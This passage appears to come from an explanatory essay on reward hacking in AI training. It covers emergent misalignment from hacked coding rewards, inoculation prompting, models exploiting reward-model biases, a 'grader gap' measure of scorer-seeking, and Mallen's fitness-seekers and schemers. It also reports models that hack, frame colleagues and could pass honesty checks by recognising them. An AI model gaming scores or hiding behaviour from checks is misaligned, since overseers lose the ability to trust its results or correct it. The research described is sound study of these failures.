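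Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 1991: rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. Static then earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because watching it never improves the next prediction, but improvement is harder to measure than error. Another method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed network given the same scene. That output doesn't change at random, so the error shrinks as a scene becomes familiar, although an endless supply of different pictures can still keep the agent watching. These methods have made the problem manageable in many games but haven't removed it everywhere.

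Language models currently seem to have the opposite problem, since training mostly rewards them for results and seldom for novelty. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that asked the models to explore and a training term that favours varied behaviour, but neither closed the gap between visible reward and hidden score.

The comparison with play depends on what animals enjoy about it. Young ground squirrels climbed larger boxes as they grew, which suggests they enjoy improving more than being surprised. Hunger and fear also interrupt their play, whereas nothing interrupted the agent watching television. Comparing training to an animal's lifetime suits this failure because the agent was still learning from the reward its designers chose, as a young animal learns from the rewards it inherits. The television example supports two conditions, the one about causing the benefit and the one about producing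 the cue without the consequence. We can learn much less from it about finished models, which usually no longer receive rewards.

### Whether cheating spreads

In the goblin case, a habit spread from one personality to others. It would matter much more if a model that learned to cheat on tests became dishonest in general. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack the scoring of coding tasks also behaved badly in tests unrelated to code.

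Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. For some models, they described the available hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. They first trained the others on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks.

All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but only two did after reading the documents. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The researchers trained the smallest model twice with the documents, changing only the random seed. In one test, it framed a colleague in 65% of trials after one run and 39% after the other. Across all six tests, it misbehaved 12.8% and 10.0% of the time. When the largest model had both the documents and the prompt, it misbehaved less after learning to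 hack than before.

Reward doesn't explain all of the bad behaviour. Two of the models misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reward training. The documents may have given them an idea of what AI models that hack are like.

Even the narrower tendency to look for new hacks depends on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open research group EleutherAI, used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also used others more often. Qwen 3 models improved significantly on new exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack.

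The wording of the training prompt can greatly affect how much reward hacking leads to other bad behaviour. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked in over 99% of cases, but their bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. Anthropic reports that in some cases its effect weakened when training repeated the same examples more times.

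The models did the same thing for the same reward with or without the added line, which changed only whether the act broke a rule. A model that has read a lot about cheats may learn from unpermitted hacking that it is the kind of character who cheats, while permitted hacking is just part of the task. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, but it fits the effects of both the added line and the documents.

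Natural selection and dog breeding offer no parallel, because a breeder can't change how a dog turns out by giving it permission. The lifetime mapping comes closer, since children who learn to bluff at cards, where bluffing is allowed, don't usually become liars. None of the six conditions covers this failure, because they concern whether a pleasure still serves its purpose, not how pursuing it changes an animal's other behaviour.

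### Hacking without wanting the score

A model can learn a reward hack as a habit, just as it learns its other behavior. A hack therefore doesn't by itself show that the model wants reward, though people often read it that way. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It may do this because skipping tests earned reward in training, without considering how its work is scored.

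Some reward hacks earn less than the intended behavior. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, the agent is meant to follow arrow tiles around a circuit and earns reward for stepping onto them. GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells, collecting reward from the same arrow each time, and continued even after noting that it was doing so. It earned 9.43 on average. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by following the circuit as intended, which is what a model that wanted reward and understood the game would have done.

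We can also make the reverse mistake, because a model whose only goal is a high score may behave well when honest work is the best way to get one. We therefore need evidence of why a model acts as it does, which counting its hacks doesn't provide.

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated this with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such preferences, for instance that reward models like answers that end by recommending a film. They then used direct preference optimisation to make it act on 47 of these preferences, leaving the other five out of this training.

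Afterwards the model also exploited the five biases left out of the training. It can't have learned this from rewarded practice, so it must have used what it had read about reward models. When the researchers instead trained it to copy high-scoring answers, it did not exploit those five. The experiment shows that a model can come to act on its beliefs about what a scorer rewards, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. This one may also have been imitating the AI models described in the documents it had read, rather than wanting a high score.

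### Measuring whose side a model takes

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One copy read that the scorer prefers a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If *f* is the style, the measure is

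grader gap = (rate of *f* when the scorer likes it) − (rate of *f* when the scorer dislikes it)

Suppose a model uses the style 80% of the time when it believes the scorer likes the style and the leaders don't, and 30% when it believes the reverse. The gap is 50 points in the scorer's favour. Because the scorer and the leaders always disagree, the method can distinguish a model that follows the scorer from one that copies whatever style it has been reading about.

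The researchers applied this to several stages of one reward-training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the scorer's favour tended to grow as training went on. When they set two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leaders, against each other, the gap stayed small. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish its task, its honesty depended on what the scorer supposedly wanted much more late in training than early on.

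They also checked the measure on a version of GPT-OSS that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On one coding style, the gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. Even the unmodified model therefore favours the scorer to some extent, and a large gap can accompany hacking but is not the same thing as hacking.

This is the most direct evidence that reward training can make a model care about its score, but it comes from one training run, and mostly from trivial choices about coding style. The definition also leaves open whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Evidence from other models is less direct. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. After OpenAI agents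 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how they were being scored.

### Which motives survive training

Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model gives a reason to expect reward-seekers. It treats motives inside an AI somewhat like traits in a biological population. A motive affects what the AI does, the training program scores the result, and the update strengthens whatever produced a high score. Mallen calls a motive "fit" if it leads to behaviour that increases that motive's influence over the finished model.

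Suppose 5 out of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that a working program would fail. A model that always writes working programs passes at most 95, while one that writes whatever passes the tests can pass all 100. Training will tend to favour the motive of passing tests, even though the developers wanted working programs. This pressure grows as more tasks have faulty tests.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen wrote in January 2026, sets out three families of motive that could get the highest possible scores:

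- *Fitness-seekers* want the score itself, or something very close to it in the chain of causes that leads to influence over the finished model.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, and score well because this keeps them in a position to get it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives, none of which is about scoring, that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Fitness-seekers have one simple goal that applies to every task. They don't have to reason, as schemers do, from a distant aim to the need for a good score. Training might erode that extra step because it never makes a difference during training. Kludges do less well on unfamiliar tasks, which may not fit any of their narrow motives, but training might not be varied enough for this to be a serious disadvantage. Many models also never try the highest-scoring behaviour in training, and reward can't strengthen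 what a model never does. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are plausible but far from certain.

Hardly any human has been a fitness-seeker in the biological sense. An animal's drives for food, sex and play look much more like a kludge than a pursuit of fitness. Our ancestors, like rats, had no concept of fitness for selection to turn into a goal. But a language model learns about rewards, tests and graders before its reward training begins, and that training can strengthen any tendency to think about them. People's failure to maximise their fitness is therefore poor evidence that models won't try to maximise their scores.

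A student who studies only for the exam is a closer comparison, but students can see their marks and still have many other motives that don't come from exams. Pursuit of the score is the failure that the evolution mapping predicts least well, and the lifetime mapping fits it only loosely.

It also shows a weakness in the condition about later checks. The mouse's gut responds to sugar whatever the mouse expects, but a reward-seeking model can behave well because it recognises a check. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may therefore score highly on honesty tests. A check protects against reward-seeking only if the model can't tell when the check applies or what it rewards.

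Mallen discusses one way to expose such models, an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its reward on the current task should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. But some fitness-seekers want to be the model that people end up using, and would refuse the reward to avoid being found out. A model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

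Developers who retrain every model that fails a test for hacking could therefore end up with models that pass the test but still hack, just as a breeder who rejects every dog that growls may be left with some that bite without growling. Developers can keep some of their best tests out of training and use them only to look for hacking. Mallen argues that even this may not be enough, because other changes to training can make a model better at recognising tests, so developers also need to find out why a model's results have improved.
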